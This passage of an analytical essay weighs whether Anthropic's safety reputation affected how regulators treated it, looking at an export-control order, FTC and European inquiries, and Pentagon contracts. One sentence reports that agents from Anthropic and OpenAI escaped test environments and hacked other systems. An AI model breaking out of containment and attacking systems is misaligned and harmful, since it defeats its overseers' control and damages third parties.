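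The order lasted 18 days. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* dates its end to 30 June, and Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the department lifted it after Anthropic added more safeguards. Officials may have singled out Anthropic because they disliked the company, or because its models worried them more than other labs' models did. The second explanation better fits how quickly they lifted the order. Under either explanation, they didn't assume that Anthropic's existing safeguards were sufficient because of its reputation for caution.

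In the autumn, regulators pursued both Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection agency, had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios then reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

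A reputation for safety may even increase a lab's risk in an FTC case. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, and a lab that advertises its caution has made more claims for investigators to check. The European case may depend on the AI Act's research exemption, which some lawyers argue covers this kind of testing, rather than on the lab's character.

### Reputation, party politics and conduct

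| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House meeting, May 2023 | A seat, despite its small size | A seat | Technical standing, with some help from reputation |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Several of its requests accepted | Opposed the bill | Reputation, until the veto |
| Pentagon contracts, February 2026 | Exclusion | A new deal | A refused contract term, then politics |
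| Export-control order, June 2026 | 18 days of restrictions | Not covered by the order | Concern about Anthropic's models, perhaps with some hostility |
| FTC and European inquiries, late 2026 | Under scrutiny | Under scrutiny | Safety incidents at both companies |

The change of government explains officials' change in tone toward Anthropic better than anything the company did. Anthropic gave much the same warnings about AI in 2023 and 2025, but Biden's officials invited it to the White House, while Trump's adviser accused it of spreading fear. Party politics doesn't explain everything, though. The Trump administration also approved Claude for sensitive work and signed contracts with Anthropic in the summer of 2025, and relations broke down only when the company refused a specific demand.

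Politics more plausibly explains the size of the punishment. The department could have ended its contract and bought from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. It wasn't necessary to ban the company from civilian agencies as well, or to threaten its business with every defence contractor.

Anthropic's safety reputation may also have made a compromise harder to reach. An ordinary supplier could have given up the two clauses for a better price. But Anthropic had said that giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so it would have lost the trust of employees and customers who believed this if it had conceded. Officials who already saw the company as ideological could also take the statement as proof that they were right.

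The government still wanted the technology, and was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos while defending the designation in court. Officials of both parties have dealt with whichever labs had the best models, whatever they thought of the labs' leaders.

Leniency remains the hardest of the three benefits to rule out, because a regulator who trusts a lab may never investigate it, and nobody outside would know. The FTC and European cases come closest to a fair test, because two companies with different reputations had similar accidents and the authorities knew about both. Regulators treated Anthropic no more gently at the start, but its reputation could still help it when they decide on penalties.
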